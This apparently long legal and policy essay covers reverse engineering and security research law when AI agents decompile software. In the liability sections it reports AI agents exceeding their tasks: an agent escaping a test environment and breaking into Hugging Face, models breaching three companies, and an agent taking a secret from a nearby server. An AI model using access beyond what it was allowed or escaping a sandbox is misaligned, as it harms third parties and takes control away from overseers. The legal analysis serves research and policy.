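EFF warned during the negotiations that the core offences could catch security researchers. A commentary in CyberScoop calls the language on recognition a positive step, but says it falls far short of encouraging legal protection. Both criticisms are fair, because a state may protect good-faith researchers but doesn't have to, as under the EU directive on computer crime.

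Some governments already want to use a protocol to add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed offences involving intellectual property, and liability for technical support providers who should have known that criminals were using their services. Depending on the wording, either proposal could affect people who break digital locks or supply analysis tools. The UN will discuss a possible protocol in January 2027, but the convention must have at least 60 parties before they can consider adopting one.

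### Seven jurisdictions compared

The table assumes a researcher who owns the device and a lawful copy of its software, works offline and has accepted a standard licence.

| Jurisdiction | May she decompile to find flaws? | May she break a lock to do it? | May a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually, as fair use | Yes, under an exemption that needs renewal every three years | Usually yes |
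| European Union | Unclear, unless she is correcting a known error | Probably for software alone, if an exception covers the copying; stricter rules apply to other content | Not for error correction or outside testing; unclear for a general search |
| United Kingdom | Probably not | No separate ban on the act for software, but the copying still needs an exception | Yes, though not for outside testing |
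| Australia | Yes, under section 47F | Yes, as the computer's owner | No |
| Canada | Yes, with notice to the vendor before she publishes a flaw | Yes, if she breaks no other statute | Probably yes |
| Japan | Yes, according to official guidance | Probably, if it does no unreasonable harm to the copyright owner | Probably yes |
| China | Probably, to study how the program works | Yes, for security testing | Unsettled |

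## Who is liable when an AI system does the decompiling?

Suppose the researcher copies the router's encrypted firmware to her laptop, uploads the file to a cloud AI agent and asks it to decrypt the firmware and look for flaws. The agent, which runs on the AI provider's servers, works out the encryption, decompiles the result and returns a report with several pages of reconstructed source code. Copyright and computer-crime law apply to what a person or company did, so applying them requires deciding whether the researcher or the provider did each of these things.

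No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent decompiled a program or broke a software lock. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated on 17 November, still lists whether using generative AI can infringe copyright among the questions the technology has raised. Most of the answers below are therefore inferences from older cases about video recorders, copy shops and DVD software, and from one recent ruling about online shopping.

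### Uploading the firmware

Uploading firmware to an AI provider puts a new copy on the provider's servers. In the United States, this copy is probably fair use if the analysis is, because *Connectix* doesn't require engineers to make as few copies as possible. But the vendor can argue that its licence doesn't cover the provider, an argument it wouldn't have against someone working alone. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that a repair company infringed copyright when it switched on its customers' computers, because this loaded software into memory and the licences covered only the customers. Congress later added an exception for maintaining and repairing a machine, which wouldn't cover a search for flaws. An AI provider is a third party like the repair company, so its copies probably have to qualify as fair use too.

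The licence can be a bigger problem, because many licences forbid customers to share the software with anyone else as well as to reverse engineer it. Under such a clause, uploading the software to an AI agent could be a breach even if the agent never decompiles anything. Australian law is more generous, since its exception for security testing also covers people acting on the owner's behalf, and a licence can't limit it.

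In the EU, Article 6(2) of the Software Directive restricts sharing information obtained by decompiling for interoperability. The restriction doesn't cover uploading the file, which hasn't been decompiled yet, but it could apply once the decompiled code is on the provider's servers. Article 6 lets an authorised person decompile on a user's behalf, so the researcher can argue that a provider that only carries out her instructions isn't one of the "others" who may not receive the information. That argument fails if the provider keeps the code for its own purposes, such as training a model. No court seems to have considered the point.

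If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she avoids all these disclosure problems because nobody else receives the firmware. The copies are plainly hers, and she still needs an exception or fair use to cover them. She also still has to deal with the lock. She may get worse results, since open-weight models did less well in the BinaryAudit tests.

### Who copies the code and breaks the lock?

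In 2008, the Second Circuit held that customers of Cablevision, a cable company, made the copies themselves when they recorded programmes on its remote servers. Cablevision owned and ran the servers, but the customer chose the programme and pressed the button. By analogy, the researcher makes the agent's copies, because she chose the file and gave the instruction.

The analogy is imperfect because a video recorder does the same thing every time someone presses the button, whereas an agent chooses how to decrypt the file, how often to copy it and which parts to decompile. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court also declined to treat customers as the only actors. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed television to them over the internet. The Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, even though subscribers picked them, partly because it closely resembled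 a cable company.

The answer matters because the provider can't automatically rely on its customer's defence. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit ruled against a commercial copy shop that had sold students bound excerpts from books. It didn't matter whether the students could have made the same copies fairly, because the shop made them for profit. An AI provider would have a better fair use argument than the shop, since it isn't selling copies of the firmware to people who would otherwise buy them. *Apple v. Corellium* also helps the provider, because Corellium was a business whose customers did the research.

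The same question applies to breaking the lock, but under stricter rules. If the agent is the researcher's tool, she is the one who circumvents, and the security research exemption can cover her. But that exemption applies to circumvention on a lawfully acquired device, and the provider's server fits that wording even less well than her laptop does. If the provider breaks the lock for her, it may be supplying a circumvention service, which no temporary exemption permits.

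Rights holders have already made a version of this argument. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a coalition called Joint Creators argued in the 2024 rulemaking that supplying a device for repairing ice cream machines would remain illegal whatever exemption the repairers obtained. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Office, wanted vehicle owners to be able to get third-party help extracting their data, but only "to the extent possible under this rulemaking".

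The most damaging comparison for an AI provider is with VidAngel, a company that decrypted films on discs and streamed them with the offensive parts removed. VidAngel argued that it was acting for customers who had bought the discs, but the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against it in 2017, reasoning that buying a disc doesn't give anyone permission to break its encryption. However, VidAngel's own staff decrypted every film before any customer watched it. An AI provider whose staff never see the firmware is in a stronger position, at least if it offers a general service and the customer supplies the file.

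### When the agent logs in to a live server

The decrypted firmware might contain the address of the manufacturer's update server and a password for it. Even if the researcher asked only for an analysis of the file, the agent might log in to test the password. This risk is realistic, since in one of Quarkslab's tests, an agent that was supposed to analyse an Android app took a secret from a server it found running nearby.

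The closest American authority is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated an AI shopping agent as its user's tool. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

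The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that this word refers to people and companies, not software. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the opinion is narrow. It covers only the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court, and expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent under other laws, including tort law.

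If the agent is the researcher's tool, she accessed the update server. That doesn't make her a criminal, because the CFAA requires *intentional* access. Unlike Perplexity's users, who meant to visit Amazon, she didn't mean to access the manufacturer's server. Her position is much worse if she watched the agent log in and let it continue, or told it to try any password it found.

Two accidents in 2026 raised the question of whether an AI company is liable when its models break into other companies' systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used a zero-day to escape from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had breached three companies. Some of the prompts had described the environment as simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to real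 systems. According to Techdirt, the general view is that CFAA charges are unlikely, since no person decided to break in.

This defence wouldn't protect someone who deliberately releases software that breaks into computers. Robert Morris's 1988 worm disabled thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause the damage, because he had meant the worm to enter computers without permission. Someone who tells an agent to get into whatever it can reach is closer to Morris than to the researcher.

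Running the agent in the cloud creates an additional problem for the provider. The ruling depended heavily on the fact that Perplexity's users reached Amazon through their own computers. A cloud agent would contact the update server from the provider's machines, so a court could more easily find that the provider accessed the server. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished, but did not overrule, its 2016 decision against Power Ventures. That company had kept accessing Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a trial judge had relied on the Power Ventures decision in March to block Perplexity's agent. A provider that ignored a similar demand from the router's manufacturer would be taking a serious risk.

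European rules on intent differ. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, so access that the researcher didn't expect shouldn't be a crime. If the access was deliberate, the promised British defence might not help, since it would reportedly require researchers to test in person. German law generally treats a person as intending a result if they recognise that it may happen and accept it. A researcher who knows that her agent tends to try passwords, and leaves it connected to the internet anyway, could therefore be liable under section 202a. No German court appears to have applied this rule to an AI agent.

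Civil claims don't always require intent. If the login crashed the update server, the manufacturer could accuse the researcher of negligence for giving the agent a network connection it didn't need, or accuse the provider of failing to confine the agent. Either claim would depend on what a careful person would have done, and courts have had little opportunity to say what careful supervision of an agent involves. Cutting off the agent's internet access would prevent the login and be good evidence of care.

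### Is the reconstructed source code still the vendor's?

A function-by-function reconstruction of the router's firmware is probably an adaptation of it in Britain and a copy or derivative work in the United States, even if the code looks nothing like the original. The model has invented the names and comments, and may have rewritten the loops, but this doesn't make the code new in copyright law. The US Copyright Act gives owners control over derivative works, including translations. The British Act explicitly counts converting a program "into or out of a computer language or code" as a translation, which is a form of adaptation.

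How much of the reconstructed code the vendor can control depends on what survived from the original. American courts often use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), in which they exclude a program's ideas, the parts dictated by efficiency or compatibility, and anything in the public domain, then compare what is left. A court would probably exclude the rounding formula in `bmp_create`, because there are few sensible ways to round up to a multiple of four. A reconstruction of the whole program would also preserve thousands of choices about how to divide the work among functions, and some of those could be protected.

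The model's additions probably don't belong to the researcher either. The Congressional Research Service notes that US courts haven't recognised copyright in works without a human author. She could claim any names and comments she wrote herself, if they were creative enough, but not those the model produced alone. So she may be unable to stop others from copying the model's additions, even though the vendor may be able to prevent her from publishing the reconstruction.

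A vulnerability report rarely needs much code. She can describe a flaw like the one in `bmp_create` in a sentence. Quoting the two decompiled lines that show the flaw would very likely be fair use in the United States. Posting the full reconstruction would be hard to defend, because readers could compile or adapt it instead of using the vendor's program. In the EU, even a short excerpt is less certain to be lawful, because *Top System* allows the results of decompiling to be used only for correcting errors.

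If she wants to build a compatible product, she could adapt the method Accolade used against Sega. One AI session would read the decompiled code and describe what it does, and a second session would write new code from the description alone. This reduces the risk of copying, but the first session might still include protected details in the description, or the model in the second session might have been trained on the vendor's source code. No court seems to have decided whether two sessions of the same model count as separate, as two teams of engineers do.

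Reconstruction usually loses any copyright notices in the original source code. Section 1202 of the DMCA forbids removing such information in some circumstances, and programmers relied on it when they sued GitHub over an AI coding assistant trained on their work. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected what Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls an attempt to "stretch" the section into a new source of liability. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) describes the case as one about AI training, so it doesn't settle how the section applies to decompiled code. The ruling still makes section 1202 less promising for vendors, as does the fact that the compiler discarded any notices in the comments before the researcher received the program.

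### When is an AI model a circumvention tool?

The provider faces a separate risk for what it supplies, whoever broke the lock. Under section 1201(a)(2), nobody may make, offer or provide any technology, product or service that meets at least one of three tests. The wording is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*:

- **Purpose.** It is "primarily designed or produced" to circumvent an access control.
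- **Other uses.** It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
- **Marketing.** The supplier, or someone acting in concert with it, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

Section 1201(b) applies the same tests to tools that defeat copy controls. These controls restrict what people can do with a work they can already access, such as copying a readable file.

A general-purpose model should pass all three tests. Its developer designed it for a wide range of tasks, and decrypting firmware makes up a tiny share of its commercial use. Marketing is the main risk, because one advertisement promising to unlock any router could make the model fail the third test.

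A model trained for security work has fewer other uses, but it still has many that involve no lock, such as reading unencrypted binaries and checking patches. Its developer should be more careful about add-ons, because the ban also covers any "part" of a product. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a federal judge in California applied the ban to DVD-copying software despite its lawful uses, partly because one portion of the program existed only to defeat the discs' encryption. A plug-in that only decrypts one manufacturer's firmware could fail the purpose test in the same way. The model's own ability to break encryption is harder to isolate, since nobody can point to the part that contains it.

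The same tests apply when a model is downloadable or free. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a free DVD-decryption program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict what the program did. If someone retrains an open-weight model to strip locks from software and advertises it for that purpose, that person is the obvious defendant. The original developer shouldn't be responsible for the new version's marketing unless the two were working together.

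Congress allowed some research tools. The interoperability exception lets people develop the tools they need and, within limits, share them. An encryption researcher may make a tool and give it to a collaborator. The security testing exception also permits distribution, but only of tools for the "sole purpose" of testing that qualifies under section 1201(j), and only if they don't "otherwise" violate the ban. It's hard to see what distribution the second condition still allows. A general-purpose model doesn't have a sole purpose, so its developer would have to rely on passing the three tests.

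The agent probably also wrote a decryption script. If the researcher deletes the script or keeps it to herself, she has a good argument that she hasn't broken the ban, because its list of forbidden acts ends with "or otherwise traffic in", which suggests that Congress had suppliers in mind. If she posts it online, the purpose test is a serious problem for her, even if a general-purpose model wrote the script.

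The minimum award of $200 also applies to each device supplied or service performed, so a provider that lost a case over 10,000 sessions could owe at least $2 million. The recent AI-related suits under section 1201, however, concern the collection of online data, not models as lock-breaking tools. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that extracts Google's search results, but allowed Google to file again (Masnick and Dark Helmet, *dmca 1201*). Reddit has brought a similar case against SerpApi and Perplexity. YouTube creators are suing Apple for collecting their videos to train models, and Apple says they have invoked the wrong part of the law (Law360, *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*).

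### When is it a hacking tool?

Computer-crime laws have separate offences for tools used to break into systems, rather than to unlock copyrighted works. The common model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty that the United States, Britain and Germany have joined. The article covers making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the supplier intends someone to use it for one. It also covers passwords and access codes, but excludes tools for authorised testing or protecting a computer system.

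Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, has no primary-purpose requirement. It's an offence to make or supply an "article", including a program, intending it to be used for a computer crime. It's also an offence to supply one *believing that it is likely* to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. Read literally, the second offence could apply to the supplier of almost any popular security tool, since some users will surely be criminals. Prosecutors' guidance avoids this result, though like the American charging policy, it isn't law. Under it, prosecutors should consider, among other things, whether the tool is widely available through legitimate channels and what people mostly use it for.

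Germany's tool offence, section 202c, also carries up to two years in prison. Security companies feared that it would outlaw their products. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the offence covers only programs that someone developed or modified with criminal use in mind, and that this intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or advertising. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the offence.

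No reported case seems to apply these offences to an AI model. The likely results are:

| Rule | General-purpose model | Security-tuned model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201 | Lawful unless marketed for breaking locks | Lawful, but a separate unlocking feature is risky | Same tests; whoever retrains it answers for the new version |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Not covered, as crime isn't its main purpose | Not covered if built for defence or authorised testing | Not covered unless someone adapts it for crime |
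| UK section 3A | Unlikely to apply without criminal intent | Riskier if the supplier ignores signs that a customer is a criminal | Clearest case of supplying an "article" |
| German section 202c | Not covered | Not covered if its design and marketing show a lawful purpose | Not covered unless modified for crime |

Downloadable models are a distinct case in Britain because the user receives a file. A cloud customer receives only access to a service, so a prosecutor might have to treat the exploit that the service writes as the article. A provider that supplied an exploit to a customer who had announced a plan to attack a hospital would have little defence on either view. The developer of a downloadable model never learns of such a plan, so a belief that crime is likely would have to be based on what it knew when it released the model.

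### Provider liability after *Cox v. Sony*

If the researcher's copying infringes copyright, the vendor might prefer to sue the AI company, which has more money. Until recently, the vendor could have argued that the company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed a $1 billion verdict that record companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that knowing some customers will infringe isn't enough to prove it. A plaintiff must show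 either that the company induced the infringement, for example by promoting it, or that it provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

Seven justices joined the opinion. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but objected that the majority had ruled out other theories, such as aiding and abetting, without a good reason. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seems to have abandoned the older test of knowledge plus material contribution.

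In the firmware example, *Cox* should protect the provider of a general-purpose model even if the provider knows that some people use the model to decompile programs unlawfully. The provider of a security-tuned model should have the same protection, because much reverse engineering is lawful. The developer of a downloadable model should be at least as well protected, since it has no continuing relationship with the user. A company that advertised its model as a way to clone competitors' software could still be liable for inducement. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make suits against AI companies harder, but no court appears to have applied it to decompilation yet.

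*Cox* also leaves providers exposed to other kinds of liability. It concerned liability for someone else's infringement, so it doesn't protect a provider if a court finds that it made the copies itself. It doesn't limit the tool bans in section 1201 either, because Congress wrote those into the statute, and the majority objected to expanding liability beyond what Congress had created.

Vicarious liability also survives, and it applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, even if the company doesn't know about it. The lower court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many AI providers charge by the token, so a long decompilation earns them more than a short question. A software vendor could call that direct profit, although the provider would earn just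 as much from analysing a program lawfully.

The AI provider's ability to stop infringement is harder to deny. An internet service provider can do little more than disconnect a customer, but an AI provider can refuse a single request and may already screen requests for signs of misuse. The developer of a downloadable model can't do either once someone has downloaded it, so it has a better defence to vicarious liability than a company that supervises its users.

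## Do these laws help defenders, researchers or attackers?

Reverse engineering laws most constrain people whom a vendor can identify and sue. Independent researchers usually publish under their own names, while a criminal group in a country that won't extradite its members has little to fear from a licence clause. The laws give vendors some control over who studies their products, but customers benefit only if that control slows attackers more than it slows the people who report flaws.

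### Why slow copying was harmless

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) explains why the law could let anyone take a product apart without ruining its inventor. A rival had to notice the product, analyse it, develop its own version and bring that to market, which gave the inventor time to earn back the cost of research. If the analysis was expensive enough, the rival might give up or pay for a licence instead.

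Suppose a vendor spends $6 million developing a program that will sell for two years. The program earns $400,000 a month until a competitor appears and $100,000 a month after that. A rival needs 12 months to reverse engineer the program and six more to build a substitute. AI then cuts the reverse engineering to one month, and nothing else changes.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival enters after | 18 months | 7 months |
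| Vendor's earnings before the rival enters | $7.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Vendor's earnings afterwards | $0.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Result after development costs | $1.8 million profit | $1.5 million loss |

The cost of reverse engineering matters as well as the time it takes. Without AI, the rival has only six months of sales left. If it also earns $100,000 a month, it would make $600,000, so a reverse engineering bill of $1 million would keep it out of the market. With AI, the bill might be $50,000 and the rival would have 17 months of sales, worth $1.7 million.

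AI also makes software cheaper to develop, which the table doesn't account for. If it halved the vendor's development costs to $3 million, the vendor would make $1.5 million despite the early competition. The danger to innovation therefore depends on whether the cost of copying falls faster than the cost of inventing.

Samuelson and Scotchmer accept that some restrictions make sense when copying becomes very cheap and fast, and give two precedents. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American states banned copying boat hulls by making a mould from a finished hull. In 1984 Congress protected the layouts of computer chips. Competitors could still copy a layout to study it and use what they learned, but they had to do their own engineering work before selling a new chip. Samuelson and Scotchmer considered the chip rule economically sound, but warned that too many restrictions would hamper competition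 and innovation.

A similar rule for software would limit what a rival could sell after an AI system had decompiled a program. It wouldn't need to stop anyone from reading the binary, so it wouldn't restrict security research. Copyright already partly does this by forbidding a rival to copy the code.

### Two people looking for the same flaw

The calculation is different for security flaws. A researcher who finds one doesn't compete with the vendor, and customers are better off the sooner she finds it. Suppose she and a criminal start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Finding it takes each of them 100 days without AI or 10 days with AI. Once she reports the flaw, the vendor takes 60 days to write a fix and get it to customers.

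| Who uses AI | Criminal finds the flaw | Researcher finds the flaw | Customers have the fix | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 160 | 60 |
| Both | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 70 | 60 |
| Criminal only | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 160 | 150 |
| Researcher only | Day 100 | Day 10 | Day 70 | 0 |

If both the researcher and the criminal use AI, customers are exposed for as long as before, because the vendor still takes 60 days to fix the flaw. A law that kept AI only from the criminal would protect customers, because the fix would arrive 30 days before the attack, while a law that kept it only from the researcher would add 90 days of exposure.

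The example assumes that both people find the same flaw, which may be rare. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, cites a 2017 RAND study in which zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. If flaws stay secret that long, researchers probably report many that no attacker was about to find. Researchers and attackers may find the same flaws more often if they run similar models on the same binaries.

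### One router, five actors

The next table applies the rules from earlier sections to a router that has encrypted firmware, a licence that forbids reverse engineering, and a vendor-run update server.

| Actor | Decrypting and decompiling the firmware | Testing the update server | Who could realistically take action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Lawful for its own code; suppliers' licences may restrict the rest | Lawful | A supplier, for breach of contract |
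| Contracted tester | Lawful within the written permission | Lawful within the written permission | The vendor, if the tester exceeds the permission |
| Independent researcher in the United States | Usually lawful under copyright law and the temporary exemption, but a breach of the licence if she accepted it | Possibly a crime without permission | The vendor, mainly for breach of contract; state prosecutors, who needn't follow the federal policy on good-faith research |
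| Independent researcher in Germany | Unclear for a general search; easier to defend as the correction of a known error | A crime if she gets past protection without permission | The vendor, for copyright infringement; prosecutors, if the vendor complains |
| Criminal group beyond reach | Probably unlawful, since its purpose is an attack | A crime | Almost nobody while members stay at home; police can seize servers abroad or arrest members who travel |

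The two researchers do the same work with the same motive, but the German one runs a greater risk of prosecution. According to *Research Threats*, an archive kept by disclose.io, the prosecutor in the Modern Solution case spent much of the trial alleging that the programmer had decompiled the company's software to get the database password. The programmer said he had only opened the program file in a text editor and read the password there.

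The criminal group commits the most serious offences in the table and is the least likely to face a court. It also benefits fully from cheaper analysis, since no licence, copyright rule or reporting deadline affects how it works.

### How much research do legal threats prevent?

Research that people avoided for legal reasons is hard to count. The best attempt is a 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues of people who had posted to vulnerability mailing lists. Of the 110 researchers in the final sample, 22% had received a legal threat over their work, and two had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid studying a particular target.

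The survey asked about four other obstacles, such as lack of time or computing equipment, so that respondents wouldn't guess its purpose. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns were an obstacle as to strongly agree about the others. One respondent said they had "sat on a vuln for a decade".

The sample is weak because only 8% of the 1,369 people invited ended up in the results, and those with a bad experience had more reason to reply. Fear also did not always change behaviour, as nearly a third of those who had feared legal action disagreed that this fear had kept them away from a target.

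For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. The report gives two figures for the share of respondents who had received a legal threat, half and 69%. The higher figure seems to cover only the 86 people who had experienced a threat of any kind. If 59 of them had received a legal threat, that would be 69% of the 86 and 53% of all 112 respondents, which matches the separate figures for researchers and journalists.

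Of the respondents who had received legal threats, 63% didn't retract or change their work, and 8% reported a lawsuit. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said that fear of threats had affected what they did. That figure also covers fear of criminals, who had threatened 39 respondents. The respondents volunteered in response to posts on security websites and social media, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general.

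Interviews give a better idea of what happens after a threat. Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals, including lawyers, who support such researchers. Their paper, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, covers 130 projects and incidents that the researchers described from over three decades. Some researchers had abandoned projects. Others had found flaws and kept them secret for fear of the consequences, which leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researchers targets for theft or bribery. One researcher told Pisaniello and colleagues that a stranger had offered a large sum for a private collection of flaws and for silence. The researcher said they had considered the offer but didn't sell.

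The team recruited people because they had faced legal risk, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these decisions are, but they do explain why few threats reach a court. A lawyer who had defended several clients said that vendors often backed down as soon as a lawyer replied, while researchers said that even a weak threat took time and money to deal with. A researcher without a lawyer may give in to a claim that would have failed.

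The Research Threats archive listed 75 incidents by July 2026. In one, Maltese police searched the homes of three students after they and a fourth had privately reported flaws in a timetabling app and asked about a reward. The company said its lawyers had seen the mention of payment and a 90-day deadline as a possible threat. The archive is useful for finding cases like this but not for measuring trends, because it belongs to a group that campaigns for researchers and depends on incidents becoming public. Some entries also have nothing to do with reverse engineering, such as a dispute with the chip designer Arm over domain names.

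Surveys by campaigners deserve more caution. The CyberUp Campaign reported in 2020 that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The campaign wanted to change the law, and far more professionals worry about prosecution than are prosecuted.

American researchers may also have less to fear than they did when Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran their survey. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, write that the risks under the anti-hacking and circumvention laws are better understood and in some respects "considerably improved". Some of the people Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed doubted the improvement would last, because it depends partly on non-binding guidance. Together, the studies show that legal risk prevents or delays a meaningful amount of research, but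 they don't show how many flaws stayed unfixed as a result.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers use AI, but public reports contain few cases of them using it on compiled programs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive in late 2025 at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In November 2025, Anthropic described a more ambitious operation in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group attacked live networks, largely with widely available penetration-testing tools.

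By May 2026, Google was warning that AI made it easier for adversaries to reverse engineer applications. The main example that month was the first publicly documented zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI, which bypassed two-factor authentication in an administration tool. But the tool was open source, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, so the criminals could read its source code without decompiling it.

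The strongest evidence about patches is a system called exploit_agent, which Google described on 16 November 2026. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google's researchers found it on an exposed server. The system examined software updates, identified the flaws they fixed, wrote exploits and attacked computers without the updates, all without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

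Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Google didn't say how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into.

This is patch diffing by criminals, but it may not have involved binaries either. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each update, and attackers can often read such code directly. The article appeared on a minor technology site and is weaker evidence than Google's own account, but the detail is plausible given the operator's interest in websites.

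Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* concluded in September 2026 that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Statistics on disclosure and exploitation can show how fast attackers move, but seldom how they found a flaw.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers aren't decompiling software with AI. An AI company can see misuse of its service, and a security company can see an attack on a customer, but neither can see someone running an open-weight model on a decompiled binary at home. Google's researchers learned how exploit_agent worked because its operator had left the server exposed.

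### The vendors' case

Vendors say restrictions give them time to fix flaws before criminals use them. A dispute between Microsoft and a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse supports part of this argument. Between early April and mid-May 2026, the researcher published exploit code for six Windows flaws without coordinating the release. Attackers used three of the flaws soon afterwards, and Microsoft had to issue emergency patches, according to TweakTown.

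In a statement quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft called such disclosures "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". The researcher claimed to have reported the flaws to Microsoft first. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) uses the dispute to warn against treating disclosure as a crime. Microsoft later said it didn't intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone.

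The three attacks are good evidence that publishing a working exploit before a fix can harm customers, but they do little to support a ban on decompiling, because the harm came from the publication. A researcher who found the same flaws in the same way and waited for the patches before publishing would have made Windows safer. Threatening researchers may also backfire if it persuades them to keep flaws secret or sell them.

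Makers of security products have a better argument for secrecy. Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A product that detects attacks can't fully meet this standard, since anyone who knows exactly what it looks for can try to evade detection. Some makers therefore refuse to sell to researchers or require a minimum number of licences.

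Elze argues that such policies stop few attackers, who can find copies of the products on university download sites, in customer trials and among files submitted to malware-scanning services. The policies do hinder small laboratories, which might otherwise tell buyers what a product misses. Elze works for a consultancy that does this kind of analysis, but the point about leaked copies is hard to dispute. Secrecy can still delay attackers who have to work out the detection rules, but AI has shortened that delay, and a contractual ban on analysis adds little to it.

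Prosecutions deter some offenders, at least for a while. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018 that made arrests and closed websites. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

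The study supports enforcing laws against attacks. It doesn't cover copyright limits or licence terms, and prosecutors don't need those to charge someone who breaks into a network. It gives some support to officials who worry about weakening computer-crime law, since a badly drafted defence for researchers could make these prosecutions harder.

Vendors also point out that many researchers already have permission. Apple's bug bounty rules, for example, let participants decompile its software if they share the results with the company. BSA, a software industry group, told the US Copyright Office in an earlier exemption round that almost all software companies had processes for working with independent researchers.

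Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested that claim by having four established researchers ask 75 makers of consumer products for permission to study one product each. The team left 22 companies out of its analysis, mostly because it couldn't confirm that they received the request. Only 15 of the other 53 agreed. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Most companies that agreed wanted advance warning of the findings. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

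Bug bounties have spread since 2017, and the EU will soon require disclosure policies, so more companies would probably give researchers permission today. But a policy for receiving reports doesn't necessarily permit decompilation, and a vendor that controls publication can hide an embarrassing result. Permission works well for researchers content to study what vendors invite them to study, but it helps less when a company doesn't want scrutiny, as in the case of Newag's trains.

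### Patch analysis when exploits take hours

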